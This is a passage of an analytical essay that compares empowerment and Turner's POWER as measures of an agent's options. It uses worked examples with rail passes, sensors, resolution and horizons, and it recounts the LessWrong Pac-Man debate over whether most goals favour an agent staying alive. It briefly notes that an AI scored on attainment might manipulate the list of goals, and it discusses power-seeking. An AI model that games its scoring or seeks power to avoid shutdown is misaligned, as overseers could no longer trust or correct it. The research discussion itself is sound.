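Their noise has the same variance for every variable, which creates a hidden weighting between different kinds of control. In their bicycle task, the variance is 0.001 (a standard deviation of about 0.03) both for angles in radians and for angular speeds in radians per second. The bicycle's lean can vary by 24 degrees in total before it counts as fallen, which is about 13 standard deviations, while its tipping speed can vary by about 400 standard deviations. The measure therefore distinguishes about 30 times as many tipping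 speeds as lean angles. Measuring time in minutes with the same variance would make this ratio 60 times larger. The bicycle did stay upright from a wide range of starting positions, so this particular weighting worked well enough.

Jung and colleagues say that the noise can represent limited precision in either the agent's actions or its sensors. Both interpretations give the same number of bits, but the difference matters to anyone who wants the object in a particular place. Noise in the actions is an assumption about the agent's skill, since it makes the agent sometimes miss. If only the sensor is noisy, the agent puts the object in the right place but can't confirm it, so the noise only affects which outcomes count as the same.

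It also matters where the noise enters. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin and colleagues apply the linear Gaussian channel to actions weak enough for their effects to be roughly linear. They distinguish noise that disturbs the system while it moves from noise in the final observation. The dynamics amplify the first kind along with the agent's actions. For one motor with gain $g$, power budget $P$ and disturbance variance $N$, the capacity is

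$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{g^2P}{g^2N}\right)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

The gain cancels, so a state where small pushes have large effects scores the same as one where they have almost no effect. If $P$ is three times $N$, every state has 1 bit of empowerment. Adding observation noise of variance $V$ changes the denominator to $g^2N+V$, and states with a higher gain then score higher. Tiomkin and colleagues therefore consider observation noise essential for comparing states, and write that it "effectively determines the resolution" of the final state.

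### Many bits in a tiny ball

A second position very close to the first adds little to most people's options, just as a second car of another color added little to a traveler's. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can nevertheless be arbitrarily large when all of an agent's skills lead to nearly the same place. For any ball of radius $\varepsilon$ that contains infinitely many states, and any number $K$, they construct a world in which the agent has $K$ skills, each leading to a different point inside the ball. Empowerment is then $\gamma\log K$, but for any bounded reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$.

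With a random stopping time, any $K$ permanent places that the agent can reach in one step give $\gamma\log K$, whatever the size of the ball. The size affects the proof only through the rewards. Any two points in the ball are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so their rewards differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the agent has reached its point by the time of the reading with probability $\gamma$.

For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and an agent can choose among a million points within 1 millimeter of a center. Its empowerment is 17.9 bits, but if rewards change by at most one unit per meter, choosing the best point instead of the worst gains at most 0.0018 units. If the agent can instead choose between two places a meter apart, its empowerment is only 0.9 bits, but the choice can gain up to 0.9 units.

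Ji and colleagues' guarantee for worlds with finitely many states gives about 6 units of reward for 17.9 bits, which seems to contradict this. The result differs because the guarantee's prior makes each state's reward independent of every other's, so two points a micrometer apart can have completely different rewards.

If a prior treats all outcomes alike, so that it stays the same when outcomes swap labels, the average difference in reward is the same for every pair of outcomes. Suppose rewards change by at most one unit per meter. Two outcomes a millimeter apart then differ by at most 0.001, so every other pair must also differ by at most 0.001 on average, even if the two outcomes are a meter apart. This makes the choice of outcome nearly worthless. Goals that match counting can therefore give the agent something to gain only if their rewards change abruptly between neighboring states.

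For some real goals, a small change in position does make the difference between success and failure. A bolt that stops a millimeter short of its socket leaves the door unlocked. For many others, success changes gradually, and a goal average can use distance directly. Suppose line X runs across the middle of a table 1 meter square, and square Y is at the table's center. Someone wants an object at a random point on the table, and the agent puts it as close to that point as it can within X or Y. The object ends up 25 centimeters from the target on average in X and 32 centimeters in Y, so X is better. This comparison doesn't require choosing a cell width, but it does require choosing the table and deciding that ordinary distance is what matters.

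### Splitting a state

Ji and colleagues correct for one effect of resolution. When a modeler splits a state into several, independent rewards for the pieces partly cancel out, which makes the agent's choices seem less important. To offset this, they give the reward for state $s$ a variance of $1/b(s)$, where $b$ is a reference distribution that assigns each state a share of the total.

Their example has two states, each with a reference share of 1/2, so each state's reward has a variance of 2. Suppose a skill leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 2 with probability 0.2. Its expected reward has a variance of $2(0.8^2)+2(0.2^2)=1.36$. Splitting each state in half changes the skill's probabilities to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Each new state has a share of 1/4, so its reward has a variance of 4, and the variance of the expected reward is still $4(0.4^2+0.4^2+0.1^2+0.1^2)=1.36$. If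 every state's reward had a variance of 1 instead, splitting the states would halve the variance of the expected reward from 0.68 to 0.34.

This correction works only if the agent can't choose between the halves. An agent that can choose only between the two original states has 1 bit of empowerment and an average best reward of 0.80. If it can also choose between the halves, it has 2 bits, and its average best reward rises to 2.06. So the correction doesn't help with X and Y, where the agent can choose any of the finer cells.

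The modeler also has to choose the reference distribution. Ji and colleagues offer the uniform distribution as an example, but their theorem allows any distribution that gives every state some probability, and what counts as uniform depends on how the modeler has divided the world into states. With the lamp that one agent can set to one of three colors and the door that another agent can leave open or shut, there are five outcomes, and a uniform reference gives an average best reward of 1.89 for the lamp and 1.26 for the door. If the lamp also flickers in one of ten random patterns that nobody can control, and the modeler starts recording the pattern, there are 32 outcomes. A uniform reference over these gives averages of 1.51 for the lamp and 3.19 for the door, which reverses the order. If the modeler instead keeps each color's original probability and divides it among the ten patterns,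 the averages go back to 1.89 and 1.26, but nothing about the lamp or the door determines which reference is right.

Empowerment handles this case better. The flicker carries no information about the agent's action, so empowerment is still 1.58 bits for the lamp and 1 bit for the door.

POWER with an independent reward for each state does worse. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, and outcomes that last, it starts at 0.75 for the lamp and 0.67 for the door. Recording the flicker lowers the lamp's POWER to 0.58, because each color now gives the average of ten independent rewards, which is usually close to 1/2. Splitting states that the agent can choose between raises POWER instead, because the agent can take the best of more rewards. Shrinking the cells from 5 centimeters to 5 millimeters therefore reverses the ranking of X and Y under this version of POWER too, from 0.95 for X and 0.80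 for Y to 0.9950 for X and 0.9975 for Y.

However, Turner and colleagues define POWER for any distribution over bounded reward functions, so the rewards of neighboring states can be similar instead of independent. For example, suppose the reward is constant within each block 10 centimeters wide and independent between blocks, and that X covers ten blocks while Y fits inside one. X then has a POWER of 0.91 and Y has 0.5, and dividing the blocks into finer cells changes neither number. Empowerment gives the same ranking if the modeler uses the blocks as cells, but the modeler can't tell that 10 centimeters is the right width without knowing how quickly people's goals change with distance.

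## Which comparisons survive, and whether an agent's body can settle the choices

Some comparisons don't depend on what the sensors report or what people want. Suppose a city rail pass lets its holder spend the evening at any of six stations, and a regional pass covers the same six plus four more. If the outcome is the station where the holder ends up, the city pass never ranks strictly higher under any sensor map or goal distribution.

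The proof is short. Let $\mathcal{W}_n(A)$ and $\mathcal{W}_n(B)$ be the outcomes that an agent can bring about in $n$ steps from situations A and B, described in full detail. Say that A contains B if every outcome in $\mathcal{W}_n(B)$ is also in $\mathcal{W}_n(A)$. In a deterministic world, any sensor map $f$ then gives

$$|f(\mathcal{W}_n(B))| \le |f(\mathcal{W}_n(A))|,$$

because each observation available from B is also available from A. For any reward function over these outcomes, the best outcome available from A is at least as good as the best from B, and averaging over reward functions can't change that. Ties are possible. If the sensors report only whether the traveler is at the zoo, which is one of the city stations, both passes give 1 bit.

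The mazes that Klyubin and colleagues used include natural examples. The agent can stand still, so in $n$ steps it can reach any cell at most $n$ steps away. If a dead end has a single neighboring cell, every route out goes through that neighbor, so every other cell takes one fewer step to reach from the neighbor than from the dead end. The dead end itself is one step from the neighbor. At every horizon of at least one step, the cells reachable from the neighbor therefore include all those reachable from the dead end. Most pairs of cells have no such relation, because each cell is close to something that is far from the other.

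### Containment when outcomes are uncertain

When outcomes depend on chance, each action gives a probability distribution over outcomes, and an agent can mix these distributions by choosing its action at random. A contains B if mixing A's actions can reproduce every distribution that B offers. Suppose a mystery ticket offers two trains. One goes to the museum 80% of the time and to the zoo otherwise, and the other has those chances reversed. No single train on the city pass has these odds, but a passholder can match either mystery train by choosing randomly between the museum train and the zoo train with the same probabilities.

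Empowerment can't be higher at B than at A, because an agent at A can imitate each of B's actions with a random mixture of its own. The outcome then carries no more information about the imitated action than about the action the agent actually took. The best expected reward can't be higher at B either, because a random mixture of actions never has a higher expected reward than the best action in it. Both arguments still hold after any sensor map merges outcomes.

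Nasser (2017) proves in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels* that containment is also the only case in which A does at least as well for every goal distribution. The theorem concerns a sender who wants a receiver with a fixed decoding rule to recover a message. One channel contains another exactly when the best chance of success with the first is at least as high as with the second, for every distribution of messages and every decoding rule. If we treat messages as goals and use the decoding rule to specify which goal each outcome satisfies, this chance is average attainment.

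So if B offers even one distribution $q$ that A can't reproduce, some goal favors B. Geometrically, a flat surface separates $q$ from everything A offers, and the coefficients of that surface are a reward function $R$ with

$$\sum_x q(x)R(x) > \max_{p\in\mathcal{R}_n(A)}\sum_x p(x)R(x).$$

Suppose lever A can set the chance of a train going east anywhere from 0% to 80%, and lever B anywhere from 50% to 100%. Lever A gives more empowerment (0.62 bits versus 0.32), but someone who needs to go east does better with lever B.

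The comparison here allows only mixing the agent's actions. Claude Shannon's older ordering of channels, which *A Characterization of the Shannon Ordering of Communication Channels* (2017) analyzes, also allows scrambling the output. His ordering is enough to compare capacities but not goals, because relabeling the outputs would make an interface with swapped connections count as a working one.

### What can undo containment

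Whether one option contains another can depend on the agent's action set. The dial contains the six presets if the agent can push with eight different strengths, but not if it can push with only two. Containment can also depend on feedback, since the cue lever contains the noisy lever only if the agent can react to the light.

The choice of horizon is only a limited problem. If outcomes are complete states of the world, containment at one horizon carries over to every longer one, because the agent can reach the same state from A and then continue as it would have from B. Containment can still fail at shorter horizons if the agent takes longer to get going from A. It can also fail at longer horizons if outcomes leave out part of the state. Suppose that within an hour a car can reach every town that a truck can, but then runs out of fuel. After two hours the truck may be in towns that the car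 never reaches. Containment fails here because the outcomes record only the town and omit the remaining fuel.

Adding detail to the outcomes can break containment. If an outcome includes which pass the traveler is holding, the regional pass no longer contains the city pass, because one traveler ends the evening with a regional pass and the other with a city pass. Someone must therefore still decide which details could matter to anybody. After that, a comparison based on containment holds however the outcomes are further merged or weighted.

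### When neither situation contains the other

Suppose a coast pass covers the central station, the harbor, the beach and the lighthouse, while a mountain pass covers the central station and the summit. With full sensors, the coast pass gives 2 bits and the mountain pass gives 1. If the sensors report only whether the traveler is at the summit, the coast pass gives 0 bits and the mountain pass still gives 1.

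In a deterministic world, merging outcomes can always reverse the ranking of two situations, A and B, if each reaches at least two outcomes, including one that the other lacks. Merging all outcomes except one that only B reaches leaves B with two distinguishable outcomes and A with one, so B ranks higher. Doing the same with an outcome that only A reaches puts A ahead.

The rule holds only if each situation can reach two outcomes. A ticket to the airport and nowhere else gives 0 bits under every sensor map, so merging can't rank it above the coast pass. A goal distribution can favor a situation with a single outcome like this one, for example when the traveler has a flight to catch. The rule can also fail when outcomes depend on chance. Merging the two platforms is the only merge available for the levers above, and it reduces both to 0 bits, so it can't rank either one higher.

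The result shows that some sensor map reverses the order, but a sensor that reports only the summit is strange, and one could reasonably object that no real agent has such a sensor.

### What a body settles

Klyubin, Polani, Nehaniv and Salge would probably reply that the agent's body settles these choices. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues write that empowerment "derives only from the embodiment", meaning how the agent's sensors and actuators link it to the world. On this view, a bat with a hawk's eyes would be a different animal, and a modeler who gets the bat's sensors wrong has made a factual error rather than a modeling choice. Salge and colleagues apply the same standard to resolution. If rounding positions to whole numbers makes some places seem more empowered, they call the difference an artifact, unless the agent's own sensors round that way.

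An experiment with a pushable box shows why this defense is appealing. In a grid world, an agent that senses only its own position has the same empowerment everywhere, while one that also senses the box has more empowerment near it. Although the scores differ, both seem right, because a box is of no use to an agent that can't tell whether the box has moved.

However, Salge and colleagues also suggest that a designer who wants an agent to focus on changing its location could calculate empowerment from a location sensor alone. The agent keeps its other sensors, so its body doesn't determine this choice. Klyubin and colleagues did something similar in a simulation of a cart with a pole hinged to it. The system has four variables, but they measured empowerment over the pole's angle alone, and the cart then kept the pole upright. Someone who wanted the pole upright would also watch its angle.

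The case for letting an agent's body settle the modeling choices should be strongest for resolution, because real sensors have a definite amount of noise. But resolution made a large difference when Klyubin and colleagues measured the empowerment of a real robot. They had a Sony AIBO robot dog tilt its head at random every two seconds while an infrared sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, then sorted 1,000 tilts and readings into bins. The same robot's empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits, depending on how many bins they used. A good enough model of the sensor's noise could in principle replace the bins.

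A body also limits which actions are possible and how strong they can be. It doesn't determine how long an action lasts, unless the agent runs on a clock, as a digital controller does. Whether the agent can react in time also depends on its body. By this defense, a robot or an animal that can see where it is going should get a closed-loop score, but the researchers who make the defense mostly calculate open-loop ones.

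An agent's body settles the horizon less than it settles any other modeling choice. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of their model, and illustrate its effect with a predator chasing prey. The chase takes time and energy, which lowers the predator's empowerment in the short term, but a successful hunt prolongs its life and so raises its empowerment in the long term. Lengthening the horizon therefore shifts the favored action from resting to hunting. The predator's body supplies several natural timescales, such as its reaction time, the time until it starves and its lifespan, but doesn't determine which one to use.

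Many of the agents that people now want to score don't have a body in this sense. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that AI outside robotics needs "some kind of substitute for embodiment", such as a defined interface between agent and world, but someone has to design that interface.

### Where the sensors came from

Even when an agent's body does settle the sensor map, using its sensors to define outcomes brings into the measure the purposes for which those sensors were selected or designed. Eyes and ears take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, and evolution tends to keep them only where they help an animal survive and reproduce. Similarly, an engineer gives a warehouse robot a barcode reader because the robot's job involves barcodes.

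Klyubin and colleagues say nearly the same thing, but as a point in empowerment's favor. They suggest that the structure of sensors and actuators could incorporate much of the evolutionary "experience" of relevant dangers, so an animal would only need to fine-tune its behavior by maximizing something like empowerment. That may explain well why empowerment would work in animals, but it makes it less impressive that empowerment needs no goals.

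A defender can answer that sensors contain much less information than a list of goals. An eye that distinguishes ripe from unripe fruit doesn't determine which to pick, and the same eye helps in finding a mate or avoiding a cliff. Nobody designed it for a particular pair of situations, either. I think this is right, but in a deterministic world empowerment fills in what the sensors leave out by giving every distinguishable outcome equal weight. Natural selection probably didn't favor that weighting, since an animal that can distinguish a thousand shades of leaf but only two kinds of predator has more reason to care about the predators.

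Perhaps empowerment could choose the sensors too, which would remove the need for outside priorities. Klyubin and colleagues tried this with a simulated agent on a grid whose central cell gives off a signal. The agent's sensor reports which of its detectors picks up the strongest signal, and an evolutionary algorithm placed the detectors to maximize four-step empowerment. Up to 11 cells from the center, the best designs were clumps of detectors that roughly located the source. From 12 cells on, they were arcs that gave only its direction, though the experimenters had specified neither shape.

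However, they had limited the sensor to 20 detectors within a 21-by-21 square and subtracted a small penalty for each one. Some limit or penalty is necessary because finer sensors never lower empowerment, so maximizing it alone would favor sensing everything. When they instead evolved the actions for a fixed sensor, many quite different designs were equally good. Empowerment can therefore help to design a body within set limits, but those limits and the horizon have to be chosen on other grounds.

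Salge and colleagues call the extreme case the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can reach every state from anywhere has the same empowerment everywhere. So does an agent that senses a record of all its past actions, because every action sequence then produces a different observation. They conclude that the measure needs limits on what an agent can sense and do, and call finding the right limits an open research question.

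### The same dispute about POWER

A record of past actions causes the same trouble for POWER. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter called ofer imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state of the world includes the blog, no two action sequences lead to the same state, and the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. With independent, identically distributed rewards, all states at a given step then have the same POWER. Ofer concluded that POWER depends on arbitrary modeling choices unless someone picks the reward distribution carefully.

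Alexander Turner, the lead author of the POWER paper, replied with POWER's version of the embodiment defense in a post titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (*MDPs are not subjective* on Turner's own site). In the video game Pac-Man, Turner's example, most reward functions favor avoiding the ghosts because dying leads to a single permanent "game over" state. A critic might say that "game over" is really 5 googolplex different states, in which case most reward functions would favor dying immediately. Turner answers that this is a factual claim about how the agent encodes what it sees, and that it is false.

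Another commenter objected that this only moves the subjectivity into the choice of encoding. If Pac-Man is described with just three states (the start, death by ghost, and living happily ever after), staying alive offers no more options than dying. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding. He said that to predict what future agents will do, one should consider the encodings people might really give them, choose a plausible reward distribution for each, and see what follows.

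That is a good answer for prediction, because an agent someone builds will have a definite encoding. It is less useful for measuring how much power a person has, since nobody gives the person a list of states.

Ofer then proposed adding to any environment a log of the agent's actions that affects nothing else. Turner accepted that, absurd as it seemed, this removes the tendency to favor staying alive for most goals defined over states that include the log, because a goal can then directly reward any sequence of actions, even those of an agent that is already dead. But the goals people actually give to agents mostly ignore such logs. If the reward distribution also ignores the log, POWER is the same as before.

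I find ofer's original point persuasive here, because the repair is to choose a suitable reward distribution. For empowerment, the equivalent repair is to choose a sensor map that leaves out the log of the agent's actions. If an agent has two possible actions at each of ten steps and observes this log, its empowerment is 10 bits whether it is free or locked in a cell. Leaving out the log restores the difference between the two cases, but whoever leaves it out has judged that nobody's goals concern the log.

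### Counting the shuffled versions

Turner's more general defense is that many comparisons hold for most reward distributions. Turner and colleagues define "most" by shuffling which states get which rewards. In the example of the coast and mountain passes, the goal of spending the evening at the summit favors the mountain pass. Shuffling that goal among the five stations gives five goals. Three favor the coast pass, one favors the mountain pass, and the one for the central station is a tie. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote.

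Their theorem covers whole futures instead of evening destinations, and represents each policy by how much discounted time it spends in every state. An option is useful if it is strictly best for some reward function. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every useful option at B into an option at A. If a reward distribution gives B more POWER, applying the same swap to it produces a different distribution that gives A more. So among the versions of a distribution made by shuffling rewards between states, at least as many favor A as favor B, at every discount factor. If A also has useful options left over, then for at least some reward distributions, more versions favor A than favor B.

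*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the approach from perfectly rational agents to many other decision procedures, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them toward different outcomes.

Empowerment has a close counterpart, in which sensor maps do the voting. Let $\varphi$ swap pairs of outcomes so that every outcome available from B turns into one available from A. If a sensor map $f$ ranks B higher, then applying the swap before the sensor ranks A higher:

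$$|f(\varphi(\mathcal{W}_n(A)))| \ge |f(\mathcal{W}_n(B))| > |f(\mathcal{W}_n(A))| \ge |f(\varphi(\mathcal{W}_n(B)))|.$$

The outer inequalities hold because the swapped version of A's outcomes includes all of B's, and A's outcomes include the swapped version of B's. So A wins or ties the vote among the shuffled versions of any sensor map. For example, with sensors that single out one of the five stations, the coast pass again wins three to one.

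In a deterministic world, a suitable swap exists whenever A reaches at least as many outcomes as B. Empowerment with full sensors therefore agrees with the majority of shuffled sensor maps, apart from ties. When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no suitable swap in either direction, as with the reliable and unreliable drinks machines.

These majorities are weaker than they sound. Turner and colleagues note that "most" here counts every shuffled version equally, although people may be likelier to hold some goals than others. Averaging the shuffled versions equally also produces a goal distribution that treats every state alike, so this count relies on much the same symmetry as the uniform prior. Each majority also compares only two situations. Most distributions may rank A above B, and most may rank B above C, without most of them doing both.

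The vote also does not protect against changes in how finely the modeler divides outcomes. If the description records which of six benches the traveler sits on at the summit, the mountain pass has seven outcomes and the coast pass has four. The mountain pass then wins by six votes to three. Shuffling goals or sensors presupposes a list of outcomes, but the dispute about Pac-Man's ghosts was over the list itself.

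### What to report

One practical response is to report results over a range of settings. Salge and colleagues mapped the pendulum for several power budgets and time steps, and the upright position scored high on every map. Readers can rely on that result more than on the hanging position's score, which varies with the motor. Viteri and colleagues go further by proving their result about the display and the alarm for every positive horizon. They also name two definitions that the proof doesn't cover, one that scores whole blocks of observations and one that lets the agent react to readings along the way.

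Checking every combination of five settings each for horizon, actions, sensors and resolution, with both kinds of feedback, takes 1,250 calculations per situation. Someone also has to choose the range of settings, and "90% of settings agree" counts each setting equally, so adding ten similar sensor maps can change the percentage. A range is most informative when it includes the settings a critic would pick.

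Reporting only the cases where one set of options contains the other avoids this, but leaves most pairs uncompared. It would rank the regional pass above the city pass and leave the coast and mountain passes unranked. That could be enough for a safety rule, such as one forbidding an AI assistant from taking away options without adding any. It would be little help to an assistant choosing between two changes that each open some options and close others, and it can't measure how much a lost option matters.

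The remaining possibility is to state the goals openly, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* does. The paper says that its prior over goals belongs to an observer trying to infer what a person wants, and that records of past interactions could supply the frequencies. It also says that its measure of power has no prior, because the measure adds up a person's chances of achieving each goal on a list of candidates. But adding them up with equal weight gives the same ranking as a uniform prior over the list, and the paper itself derives such a reading. Listing one goal under two slightly different names doubles its weight.

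The advantage of an open list is that people can see what is on it. Someone who thinks the summit matters more than the beach can change the weights and check whether the ranking changes. The list can still be wrong, and the paper warns that an AI system scored on attainment might manipulate the choice of list.
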